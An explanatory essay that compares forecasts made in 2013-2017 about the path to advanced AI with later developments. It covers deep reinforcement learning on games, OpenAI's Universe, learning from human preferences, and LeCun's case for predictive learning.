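# Forecasts of the path to advanced AI made in 2013 to 2017, compared with what happened

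## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ, and people still dispute whether any existing system meets them. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers, companies and survey organisers published many forecasts about AGI. Some gave a date, and others named the technology that would lead to it: game-playing programs, household robots, voice assistants, systems that learn by predicting what comes next in a video, or language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Those technologies have now had about ten years to develop. How well a forecast can be compared with the outcome depends on the kind of claim and how precisely it was stated.

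### The field between 2013 and 2017

Many of the forecasters had just watched neural networks, an unfashionable method, succeed. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples, so programmers don't have to write rules for, say, telling a dog from a wolf. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recalled in a review article for *Nature*. Researchers commonly worried that training would get stuck at mediocre weights that no small change could improve, but this rarely happens with large networks.

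Speech recognition was the first field to shift to deep networks (networks with many layers). One set a record on a standard small-vocabulary test in 2009, and by 2012 Android phones were using versions developed from it. In 2012 deep networks also almost halved the error rate of the best rival methods in the ImageNet competition, which used about a million web images in 1,000 categories. Graphics chips contributed a lot to both results; in the speech work they made training 10 or 20 times faster.

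AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* (2021) records a Stanford University study panel's view of the field in September 2016. The panel wrote that until a few years earlier, most people classifying images had used support vector machines, an older statistical method, but that computers now did some narrow visual tasks better than humans. Robotics lagged, largely because it was far harder to collect big labelled data sets for robots than for pictures. The programs that drew the most attention came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought. Its networks learned to play Atari video games and beat a Go champion in March 2016.

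### Supervised, predictive and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, people label each training example with the right answer, such as tagging a picture as a house, a car, a person or a pet. The network turns a picture into a score for each category. The training procedure then measures how far the scores are from the correct ones, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many small batches of pictures. A typical system of 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of weights and as many training examples, which cost money to label.

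Predictive learning does not need labels. The network learns to predict a hidden part of the raw data, or what comes next. Researchers in the 2010s classed this as unsupervised learning; most now call it self-supervised. A language model applies the method to text. LeCun and colleagues described a network that learned to predict the next word in news stories and came to represent Tuesday and Wednesday by very similar sets of numbers, though nobody had labelled them as days. OpenAI's June 2016 blog post *Generative models* gives a reason to expect understanding from this kind of training, based on the size of the network. A generative model is a network that learns to produce data like the data it has seen. If its weights take up 100 megabytes and the pictures take up 200 gigabytes, it cannot store the pictures, so it has to learn regularities, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to share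 a colour, that edges run horizontally or vertically, and that certain objects appear against certain backgrounds.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This requires no labeled data, but the agent must try many actions, which is easier in a video game than with a robot that can break itself. According to the AI100 panel, the methods had existed for decades without much practical success until deep learning gave them a "shot in the arm". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, started from a database of human expert play and then improved by playing many games against itself. In 2015 LeCun and colleagues thought systems of this sort were still "in their infancy", and they expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term".

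### OpenAI's technical goals of June 2016

One web page from 2016 names nearly every route then under discussion. On 20 June OpenAI (2016), a non-profit laboratory six months old, published its technical goals under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk:

- a metric for intelligence, which would record how well an agent achieves its user's goal across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks;
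- a household robot, using a machine bought off the shelf, that could do basic housework;
- an agent that could perform a complex task described in words, and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous;
- a single agent able to solve a wide variety of games.

The metric is most useful as evidence of how OpenAI pictured the problem. All the environments would share one format for actions and observations, so the same agent could run in any of them. In this view, language is another environment for an agent to act in. OpenAI saw promising supervised algorithms for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for those tasks.

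The four founders presented the projects as a way to find general learning algorithms, and set aside a large share of their research for ideas that fitted none of the projects. They also acknowledged that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal."

### Pathways, milestones and timelines

OpenAI's goals have no dates and amount to a pathway forecast, a claim about which technology or method will lead to general AI. A milestone forecast gives a date or a probability for AI being able to do a named task, such as folding laundry. A timeline forecast says when general or human-level AI will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest survey of the period, in which machine-learning researchers were asked in 2016 for both milestone and timeline forecasts.

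*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies forecasts differently. It puts all dated predictions in one class, whether they are about a single task or human-level AI. Its closest equivalent to a pathway forecast is a "plan", the claim that a given programme, such as scanning a brain and simulating the scan, will succeed if someone carries it out.

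Methods are kept apart from tasks because the two are probably not equally hard to foresee. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) argued that capabilities are easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind them, because the economic incentives are tied to the capability. For example, buyers will pay whoever supplies the amount of computation per dollar they want, and they care much less which chip design provides it.

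A forecast date can still depend on an assumption about the path to advanced AI. Muehlhauser imagined someone who measures progress by video games. This person notes that the best general program cannot yet beat every Atari game, estimates that it will take at least 15 years for a program to beat every PlayStation 3 game, and concludes that human-level AI is at least that far away. If games turn out to be a poor measure of progress, the date loses its support even if the estimate about games was good.

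Few forecasts of the path to advanced AI include numbers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, ranging from philosophers of AI to highly cited technical authors. They asked which approaches might contribute most to machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and let people choose several. Of the 170 responses, 47.9% included cognitive science, 39.6% artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware, 35.5% large datasets and 32.5% methods that were still completely unknown.

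I would not lean on the exact figures.

Among respondents, 4.1% chose robotics and 34.9% chose "embodied systems", though the two overlap a good deal, so the labels clearly mattered. Müller and Bostrom themselves attached little significance to the particular options. The list also lacked reinforcement learning and language models, so a respondent who favoured either had to choose something broader.

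### The Brier score and signed error

A forecast with a probability attached can earn a mark. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The average of those two scores is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

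Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a researcher believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25. In general, someone who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

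Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by hedging. He summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 (best) to 2 and are double the modern ones. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Comparing forecasts with a baseline like this matters because some questions are easier than others.

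Forecasts of dates need a different measure, signed error, which is the year AI achieved a task minus the year forecasters gave. If they said 2026 and a machine did it in 2022, the error is −4, meaning it happened sooner than expected. Errors of −5 and +5 average to zero, so the average shows whether forecasts tended to be too early or too late, but not how large the errors were. Leaving out tasks that AI has not yet achieved makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. If they said 2020 and no machine has done the task by December 2026, the error is already at least +6.

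Neither measure works on a vague forecast. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons in old long-range forecasts, partly because so many lacked a clear test, a stated confidence or a baseline. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but it is harder to check a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Miles Brundage, who scored his own AI forecasts for 2016 and 2017, had trouble scoring one about "impressive" progress.

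OpenAI's goals therefore get no Brier score. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest extracting the most reasonable claim that events could refute, without overstating or understating it. The goals yield several such claims: learning algorithms can become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot; conversation and complex instructions will need new learning algorithms; learning games quickly and well will take significant advances in generative models and reinforcement learning; and progress on any of the projects will probably help the others.

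### Limits of the comparison

Nobody can make a final judgment about a pathway to AGI until someone reaches the end of it. People still dispute whether AGI exists, so a judgment made in December 2026 can only cover how far each pathway has progressed, and the one furthest along could still stall.

Abandoned methods also come back. In the late 1990s, when most of the field ignored neural networks, a system built on one was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. Around 2006, researchers used learning from unlabelled data to prepare deep networks for supervised training, which did much to revive interest in those networks. They later found that only small data sets needed this extra stage, and a reviewer in 2015 could easily have judged the approach finished. When a method returns as part of a mixture, as reinforcement learning did in AlphaGo, deciding how much credit it deserves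 is partly subjective.

The forecasts that people remember are a skewed sample. On the day OpenAI published its goals, *Fortune* ran *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve* (Vanian, 2016), which was almost entirely about the robot and mentioned language only in half a sentence at the end. VentureBeat put the robot and a chatbot side by side. Older forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the individual predictions in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Some famous forecasts were also less sweeping than people remember. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of job.

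A project list is weak evidence of what a laboratory believes, because laboratories also choose projects that make good tests. OpenAI, for example, called robotics "a good testbed". Four days before publishing its goals, OpenAI had described generative models as "one of the most promising approaches" to giving computers an understanding of the world, but the list includes no project devoted to them and mentions them only under games.

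Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and still could not tell whether the critics of the 1960s would have persuaded him at the time. Armstrong and colleagues compared the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked its optimism. The scientists should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus did better. The evidence available in 2015 also supported more than one conclusion. The networks in LeCun and colleagues' review translated sentences, captioned photographs and played many different video games, and one could answer where Frodo was after being given a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*.

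## Deep reinforcement learning and games

The project on OpenAI's June 2016 list with the strongest existing results was a single agent that could play many games. Most of those results came from DeepMind, which in three years had gone from playing seven Atari games to beating one of the best Go players in the world. For a while, much of the field expected deep reinforcement learning to produce general intelligence when applied in increasingly complex environments.

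### The argument for games

Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's co-founder, argued in a lecture at Oxford that February that reinforcement learning would be sufficient for human-level intelligence if researchers could make every part of it work perfectly. A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, builds a model of them, predicts what its possible actions would lead to, and picks the action that best serves its goal. As evidence, he cited studies of monkeys in the late 1990s, which found that dopamine neurons carry out a form of reinforcement learning. Silver, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial from the same year, shortened the idea to "AI = RL + DL", reinforcement learning plus deep learning.

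DeepMind also held that a thinking machine needs a rich stream of sensory data. People who believe this often build robots, but Hassabis preferred games. Games can supply as much training data as researchers want, run in thousands of copies at once, and produce a score. Because other people had designed the games, DeepMind's researchers could not unconsciously build tests that suited their own algorithms.

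Atari games are simple environments. In December 2016 DeepMind released DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment with mazes, fruit to collect and laser tag. In *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) suggested that much of human and animal intelligence may result directly from the richness of the environment. They wrote that someone who had grown up in a world like Space Invaders would probably not have achieved much general intelligence.

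Together these ideas make a serious argument that training on thousands of games would teach an agent to learn. An agent can learn five games by heart but not thousands, so the one thing that would help it in all of them is skill at working out an unfamiliar game. In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), Greg Brockman of OpenAI described success as a set of tasks so varied that any agent doing well across it must have learned something general.

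In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself. The opponent is always as strong as the agent, so the challenge grows as the agent improves. OpenAI (2024) has published an internal update of 12 June 2017 in which Ilya Sutskever, its research director, called self-play "a key path to AGI" and saw no upper bound to how far the challenge could grow. A month later he wrote that researchers would find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

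Neither laboratory thought its existing programs were close to advanced AI. In Popular Science's 2015 article *Google’s New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can*, Hassabis said general-purpose machines were "many decades off". Sutskever told Elon Musk in February 2016 that the unsolved problems included unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using what an agent learned on one task to do a different one) and lifetime learning. He added, "We’re also doing pretty badly with language right now."

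### How a deep Q-network learns

DeepMind's Atari program was the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it from three ingredients:

- the state, s, which is the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels;
- the actions, a, which are between 4 and 18 joystick moves, depending on the game;
- the reward, r, which is the change in score, cut down to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings work for every game.

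The network takes the state as input and outputs a number, Q(s, a), for each action. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is slightly below 1, so earlier points count for more. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q but sometimes takes a random one, in case it has missed a better one. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves fell from 100% to 10%.

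Nobody gives the network the correct values of Q. It works them out from its own next estimate. After action a, the agent receives r and sees a new state, s′. The target for Q(s, a) is then

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Training adjusts the weights to shrink (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose the network rates "left" at 2.0, the move earns a point, the best action in the next state has a rating of 3.0, and γ is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the rating of "left" goes up. When a game ends there is no next state, and the target is just r. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the moments when points arrive to the moves that led there.

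Training on frames in the order they arrive works badly because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and because an agent that currently tends to move left trains mostly on experience from the left side of the screen. DQN instead stored its most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32, which mixed old experience with new.

After training on 10 million frames per game, DQN beat an expert human player at Breakout (168 points to 31), Pong (20 to −3) and Enduro (470 to 368). It reached about half the human score at Beam Rider. It scored only 1,705 to the human's 28,010 at Seaquest, and was nearly as far behind at Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed the low scores on these last three games to the need for long-term strategies.

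The version of DQN that made DeepMind famous came out in *Nature* in February 2015 and covered 49 games, with about 38 days of play for each. On the scale given in Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. DQN reached 75% or more on 29 games. Hassabis said that it was about as good as a person at Breakout after 300 games, and that 200 games later it had found the best strategy. The researchers had not known about this strategy, which is to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall.

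Silver (2016) reported in the blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that improved versions of the DQN algorithm had reached human-level play in almost all Atari games. In 2020 DeepMind reached that level in all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark.

The "single agent" was one program with the same settings for every game, but DeepMind trained a separate network on each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Hassabis had criticised Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it could not play even noughts and crosses without reprogramming. DQN's learning procedure was general enough to need no reprogramming, which was a real advance, but it had to learn each game from scratch. Silver mentioned in 2016 that DeepMind could also train one network on several games, but that is still some way from a network that can learn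 a new game quickly. At the time, Goertzel called the work good and solid in *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI*, but doubted that it was a breakthrough.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Hassabis described the Atari agents as stimulus-response systems that did little long-term planning. Go requires a lot of long-term planning. An average position has about 200 possible moves, compared with 20 in chess. All the stones are worth the same, so programmers could not estimate who was ahead by counting pieces.

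DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's "policy network" through supervised learning to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by strong amateurs. The network then played itself millions of times and shifted toward moves that won, until it beat the original version 80% of the time. The improved network played another 30 million games, and a "value network" learned to predict the winner from one position in each. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the policy network to choose which moves to consider and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. It beat a professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

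AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, did without the human games. It has one network, which looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search that starts from these guesses looks further ahead than the network can, so it arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays the game out in this way to a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then reduces

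(z − v)² − π · log p

The first term pulls v toward the actual result, and the second pulls p toward the choices the search made. The next search begins from better guesses and finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero is the best evidence for Sutskever's idea of getting "something out of nothing". The same algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and beat the strongest existing program in each. But it had advantages that are rare outside board games. Its search could compute exactly what position every move would produce, and each game ended with an undisputed result.

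### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Researchers next turned to video games played professionally, because players see only part of the game and each match lasts thousands of moves. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a game between teams of five, and DeepMind chose StarCraft II, a war strategy game. The figures below come from the labs' own publications.

| System | Result | Practice | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 100,000 human games, then over 30 million games of self-play | About four weeks on 50 graphics chips, for the 2015 version |
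| AlphaZero (2018) | Beat the chess program Stockfish 155–6, with 839 draws | 44 million games of chess against itself | Nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | About 45,000 years of Dota 2 | 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players | 971,000 human games, then 44 days of play within a league | 32 of Google's AI chips for each of 12 agents |

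(A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

In his June 2017 update on the Dota project, Sutskever wrote that each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the game was a simplified one-against-one version and the network was very small. He expected to "solve" this version in a month, but it took two. In July the program had beaten OpenAI's own test player but still lost to people who played weirdly. On 11 August 2017 it beat the world's best players.

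StarCraft II exposed a weakness in self-play. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent can keep defeating its latest copy while only repeating the same strategies. DeepMind therefore kept a league of past and present agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. It also trained every agent on human games first, because agents without them rarely found the sequences of actions needed for a sensible plan. OpenAI Five used no human games, but OpenAI's engineers designed extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as earning gold, and limited the match against the champions to 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters.

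### Why the skill stayed in the game

Each of these programs was extraordinarily good at its game but could do nothing else. A year after OpenAI Five, OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and write simple programs. Lack of computing does not explain the difference, because OpenAI Five used about a fifth as much computing as GPT-3.

Part of the trouble was that some games rarely give rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has to climb ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull before scoring anything. Random moves almost never get that far, so the reward r is 0 in every target and there is no value to pass back to earlier states. DQN scored 0% of the human level. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results by starting the agent from points that human players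 had reached. OpenAI later reached 74,500 points using a single human demonstration. Both methods rely on a person's knowledge of that one game.

The amount of practice the programs needed was another obstacle. They could play for the equivalent of 45,000 years only because games run fast, in many copies, and can be restarted without consequence, which isn't true of an office job. A program that learned to teach fractions by trial and error would have to fail with real pupils first. "I don’t want to have a million students not learn fractions," Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher, told MIT Technology Review in 2016.

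But the strongest evidence against the learning-to-learn argument was that agents carried over little of what they learned from one game to the next. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) tested this at OpenAI in *Gotta Learn Fast*, under conditions that favoured transfer. They split 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games into 47 for practice and 11 for testing. The test levels had mostly familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. Agents had unlimited practice, then a million time steps, or about 18 hours of play, on each test level. Four people had two hours with the practice levels and one hour with each test level.

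The people averaged 7,438 points out of a possible 10,000, and the best agent scored 3,128. Without practice on the other levels, that agent scored 1,489. The same practice raised the score of a second algorithm, Rainbow, by only 8%. A simple script that repeated whatever button presses had earned points before, without looking at the screen, scored 1,904, more than the first agent without practice. Since hundreds of millions of steps of practice on some Sonic levels prepared agents only modestly for others, there was little reason to expect that training on Atari games would prepare an agent for office work.

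### What became of Universe

OpenAI had publicly set out to achieve transfer between tasks. On 5 December 2016 it released Universe, a platform that turned ordinary software into training tasks. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. Universe included more than a thousand games, as well as browser tasks such as filling in forms. bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* quotes OpenAI's aim of developing one agent that could use its experience to "quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments", which OpenAI called a major step towards general intelligence.

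Clark (2016), then an OpenAI employee, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that the "new strategic battleground" in AI was environments and computation rather than fixed datasets. He had reason to think so, since DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft were all releasing game worlds to serve as such environments.

Progress was slow from the start. Sutskever's June 2017 update, which praises self-play, also has an entry on learning new games rapidly that reads, "Fundamentally, we’re not where we want to be". By April 2018 OpenAI had moved on from *Universe* to Gym Retro, a collection of old console games that includes the Sonic levels but leaves out the browser. The *Universe* page now directs visitors to Gym Retro, which OpenAI also archived in May 2026.

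The browser tasks, known as World of Bits, best show why learning to use software from scratch failed. Each task was small, such as ticking a few boxes or forwarding an email in a window of 160 by 210 pixels. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the agent gets +1 if it completes the whole task and −1 if it doesn't, and that nearly every sequence of clicks fails. For example, if a page has 20 things to click and a task takes seven correct clicks in order, random clicking succeeds about once in 1.3 billion attempts. Until then, every attempt gets the same −1, so the agent can't tell when it got six clicks right.

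The usual remedy was to train agents to imitate people first, but they tended to copy the wrong thing. Every demonstration ended with a click on "Submit", so one agent learned to press it before ticking all the boxes. Sometimes it ticked and unticked the same box over and over. Liu and colleagues instead turned each demonstration into a rough outline (click an email title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send") and let the agent explore only within it. With ten demonstrations per task, the success rate rose from 43% to 99% for handling an email inbox and from 0% to 84% for ticking up to 12 boxes. The method never succeeded at acting on every matching post in a social media feed, and a new task still needed new demonstrations and a new reward. The survey *Personal LLM Agents* (2024) lists the same problems with this line of work: a huge choice of actions, rare rewards, and skills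 that do not generalise.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser agent at OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that the project was "way too early" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said that an agent that presses keys at random in search of a reward uses an enormous amount of computing and never starts to learn. The agent lacked a network that could already interpret what was on the screen, and he thought this ability had to come from training a language model first.

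### Human preferences and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning returned to the centre of AI through a project that began with simulated robots and Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, deals with goals that nobody can write down as a score. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a total, R, such that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 is

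exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The agent then trains on the reward model's scores instead of a game score. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. On most Atari games the agent did worse than when it trained on the real score, but it did better on Enduro because people gave it credit for approaching other cars before it had learned to pass them.

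The method needs few changes for language. A person compares two replies to the same request, instead of two clips, and picks the better one. OpenAI tried this on language models from 2019 and used it for InstructGPT in early 2022, with PPO, the same learning algorithm that had trained OpenAI Five. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Sparse reward was no longer a problem, because a language model's first attempts are already readable, and one of two such replies is usually better than the other.

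In 2024, developers began to reward models for correct answers. A computer can check a mathematics answer against a known solution and run a program against tests, so neither needs a human judge. Through this training, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's previous model.

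DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a recipe of this kind in detail in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero was not trained on any worked solutions after pretraining. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, a program marked them right or wrong, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The starting score mattered too, because a model that is right about once in six attempts gets plenty of rewards to learn from, while the agent in the web example would have failed a billion times before its first reward.

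### Computer use and unfamiliar games in 2026

Language models made the aims of Universe achievable again. Models can now work from what is on the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, as OpenAI had specified in 2016. The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, which sets tasks in real applications such as spreadsheets and email. When researchers introduced it in April 2024, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. On a corrected version of the test, Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

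Training environments have also returned. *SeekJudge* (2026), a paper on rewards for computer-use agents, cites World of Bits alongside CUA-Gym, a project to create many training tasks with checkable results for such agents. Clark's remark about the battleground now looks right for this stage of training, though training on the fixed sets of text that he thought were losing importance had to come first.

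ARC-AGI-3 is even closer to the original idea. It is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reported the same month, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

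A 30-point difference between setups means that some of the performance comes from the surrounding software. The games are also visually simpler than Atari games and don't advance until the player moves. Still, OpenAI wanted its single agent to master unfamiliar games quickly, and the systems that now do this learned from text before learning from rewards.

### Wrong path, or right path too early

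Karpathy calls the years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep". He says he was suspicious of games even then because he could not see how they would lead to something like an AI accountant. He also rejects the biological basis of Hassabis's argument. A zebra runs within minutes of birth, so the ability must come from evolution rather than trial and error. Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems.

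Patel put the opposing case to him on behalf of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The argument was that animals make sense of the world without labels or a library of text, so a machine should be able to as well. On this view, evolution supplies a way of learning but very little knowledge.

The zebra example is a good reply to Hassabis, regardless of who is right about people. He argued that reinforcement learning would suffice if it worked perfectly. That may be true, but it leaves out how much experience a learner needs when, like DQN and unlike any animal, it starts from nothing.

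DeepMind came closest to a fair test of the richer-worlds idea in 2021, with a simulated 3D environment called XLand. Its agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and could then make a reasonable attempt at hide-and-seek or capture the flag without having practised them. Variety did produce some generality, as Brockman had expected, but it extended only to other games in XLand.

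On the evidence so far, the forecasters were wrong about where general knowledge would come from and right that reinforcement learning would matter. R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 71.0% is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning was a dead end. Yang Yue and colleagues raised a serious objection in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that, given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Those training runs were small by the standards of 2026, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

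Irpan (2020), a specialist in the field, wrote in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that since 2015 deep reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than he expected, learning without labels much faster, and transfer more slowly. In other words, game-playing programs met or beat expectations, but the step from games to other tasks failed.

OpenAI's forecasts of June 2016 were more successful than its Universe platform. As OpenAI expected, the models that play ARC-AGI-3 depend on both generative models and reinforcement learning, and one of its projects helped another when PPO, which it had used for Dota 2, was used to train chatbots. Self-play, which Sutskever singled out a year later, has achieved less outside games. R1-Zero, for example, improved without an opponent, by having its answers checked against known solutions.

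## Learning by prediction, and the bet on video

Game-playing agents learned from scratch and needed enormous amounts of practice. In December 2016, Yann LeCun told NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that machines would have to learn by predicting raw data, which he thought should give them most of their knowledge. LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory and had co-written the 2015 review in *Nature*. The language models of 2026 support his general point, although the breakthrough came from predicting text and his main example was video.

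### Common sense as filling in blanks

LeCun set out the argument again in January 2017, in his talk *A Path to AI*. He argued that machines lacked common sense and could only acquire it by observing how the world works. One of his examples was a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "large" were changed to "small". The grammar is the same in both cases, so the reader must be relying on knowledge of how objects fit into containers. In another example, Mike picks up his bag and leaves the room, and a reader infers that the bag has left too.

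LeCun defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, such as the hidden part of an object, a word missing from a sentence, an earlier event, or the result of an action. Predictive learning trains a network to do this, and he called it "the missing link". Although his list included missing text, he kept returning to the example of predicting the next frames of a video.

Prediction would also let a machine plan. LeCun's proposed agent contained a simulator of the world, in which it could try out actions and pick the one with the best predicted outcome. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, it would not have to learn everything from real failures.

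### The cake and Hinton's sum

LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. The sponge was predictive learning, the icing was supervised learning, and the cherry was reinforcement learning. The proportions came from his estimates of how much information each method gives the machine:

| Method | What the machine predicts | Feedback per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, once in a while | A few bits |
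| Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Predictive learning | Any hidden part of the data, such as future video frames | Millions of bits |

Simple arithmetic reproduces these figures. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, contains 256 × 256 × 3 × 8, or about 1.6 million bits. LeCun added that the bits from prediction are "unreliable".

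He supported the comparison with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Hinton gave it in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) places in November 2014. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections that correspond to a network's weights, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. Dividing one by the other gives

10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵

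For experience to set the synapses, it has to supply about 100,000 constraints on them per second. No teacher can provide labels that fast, and rewards are even rarer. Hinton concluded that perception is the only possible source.

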